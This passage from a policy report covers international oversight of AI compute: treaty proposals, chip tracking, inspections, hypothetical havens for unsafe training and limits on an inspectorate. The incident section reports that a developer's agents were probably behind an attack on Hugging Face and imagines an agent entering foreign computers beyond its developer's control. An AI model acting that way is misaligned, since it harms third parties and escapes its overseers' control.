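| Scher and colleagues | All states, led by the US and China | Training above 10²² operations, clusters above 16 H100s, some research | Inspectors, chip registers, intelligence and whistleblowers | Sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
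| Amodei's first step | Anthropic, with a promise from OpenAI | Work at a participating laboratory | Evaluators inside the laboratory | None in law |

The plan by Trager and colleagues comes closest to the minimum coordination needed. It includes an agreed limit, some monitoring, a penalty for countries that stay out and a reason to join, while leaving most of the work to national regulators. It would still need inspections that cover military projects and a faster way to respond to emergencies.

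### What inspectors can see today

Governments can find the largest data centres fairly easily, because these sites use so much electricity and many owners announce them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Chips are harder to track after they are sold, as the scale of smuggling into China shows. One remedy is to have chips answer signals from servers at known locations. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Chinese officials summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking and shutdown features, which the company denied having built. That December, Nvidia described software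 that could check the location of its newest chips, but customers would choose whether to install it. Buyers and sellers would both have to trust any such system.

An inspector who finds a data centre may still not know what its chips are doing. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does, so limits on their connections could help distinguish the two. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared calculation and compare the results. For now, they would have to be on site. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that can report their own use reliably, even to a hostile state's rivals.

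No international body has the right to enter a data centre and check for dangerous training. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by comparison, monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities and has over 1,400 cameras. Its experience suggests that governments will accept intrusive inspections, though the system took decades to build.

### When to raise the alarm

An emergency channel would be useless if governments reported every faulty chatbot. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Schwab, Gomez and colleagues (2026) argue that governments can set thresholds to pick out incidents that require a joint response. For instance, a developer might have to report within hours if its agent had entered computers abroad and the developer could not confirm that it had stopped the agent.

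The developer first has to notice the incident. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to find that its own agents were probably responsible. An international channel would not have shortened that delay, but a duty to monitor agents during tests might have.

### Three invented havens

Suppose a dangerous system takes 500,000 H100s to train, and three countries each invite a developer to train it without safety tests.

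The first country is poor and has no advanced chips. Suppliers can stop the project by refusing to sell, and would probably notice if the country tried to buy enough chips for it through intermediaries. The country may also lack the electricity to run them. Paying it to join is not yet urgent, but would be cheap because it would give up very little.

The rich country already has 600,000 chips that it bought under American licences. Refusing to sell it more chips would come too late, because a training run may last only a hundred days and the installed chips would keep working. The sellers need to have already made inspections a condition of the licences. If an American company operates the data centre, Washington can also order the company to cut off the developer. The threat of losing access to foreign markets and banks may deter the rich country's government, but only if it expects to be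 caught.

The great power makes its own chips and can resist economic pressure, so export controls would only delay its project. Attacking a nuclear-armed state's data centres could start a war. The great power will stop only if it considers the project too dangerous or trusts its rivals to stop too. For that trust, the great power and its rivals would have to let each other's inspectors in.

| Tool | Poor state | Rich state | Great power |
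|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips | Stops the project | Prevents expansion but not the run | Delays it at most |
| Inspections as a condition of sale | Nothing to inspect yet | Can stop the run in time | Do not cover home-made chips |
| Closing markets and banks | Adds little | Strong if the state expects detection | Weak, and invites retaliation |
| Money and technical help | Cheap way to gain a member | Weak | Irrelevant |
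| Mutual restraint with inspections | Not needed | Useful | The only reliable tool |

All this changes as the compute needed falls. The next table shows how long the fall would take at two of the rates estimated earlier, threefold and tenfold a year.

| H100s needed | Years at threefold | Years at tenfold | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0 | 0 | High |
| 10,000 | 3.6 | 1.7 | Fairly high |
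| 1,000 | 5.7 | 2.7 | Unclear |
| 100 | 7.8 | 3.7 | Low |

When 5,000 chips are enough for a prohibited run, the poor country might get them from smugglers. Other governments would then depend on that country's police to find the site, so it would help if they had already given the country a reason to cooperate. The rich country could hide the run in less than 1% of its lawful computing capacity, so inspectors would have to know what every part of a data centre was doing. Rival great powers would find it harder to trust each other, because either could conceal a site of that size.

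At 100 chips, none of these tools would work reliably. Governments would have to rely on ordinary policing and on defences built in the meantime.

### Keeping the centre small

People who fear a single world authority can reasonably ask what would stop an AI inspectorate from growing into one. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) weigh the case for a central body in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* and warn that it could be slow and brittle. Three safeguards would help, though each has a drawback.

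The treaty could give the inspectorate a narrow mandate, such as counting chips and checking large training runs, with no authority over model outputs or what researchers publish. But a mandate limited to civilian training would miss military projects, and one that excluded publication would not restrict the release of open-weight models.

An expiry date would force governments to decide again whether they wanted the inspectorate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, originally ran for 25 years, and its members made it permanent in 1995. But a government could stockpile chips and wait for the treaty to lapse. Scher and colleagues chose unlimited duration, and would require any state that left to give up or disable its large clusters. That prevents governments from waiting out the treaty, but also makes it nearly impossible to leave one that has gone wrong.

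Members could also share control, so that no country could use the inspectors against its rivals. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving some seats on the governing board for the leading AI states and others for the rest of the world. If every leading state had a veto, each could protect its own laboratories, but the most powerful states might refuse to join without one.

None of these safeguards deals with the fall in the compute needed to build dangerous systems. If that amount falls threefold each year, a limit of 10²⁴ operations has to drop to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years to stop the same systems. A cluster of 16 H100s could complete a run of that size in three days. The inspectorate would then have to monitor computers that thousands of ordinary companies and universities own, or let the limit lapse.
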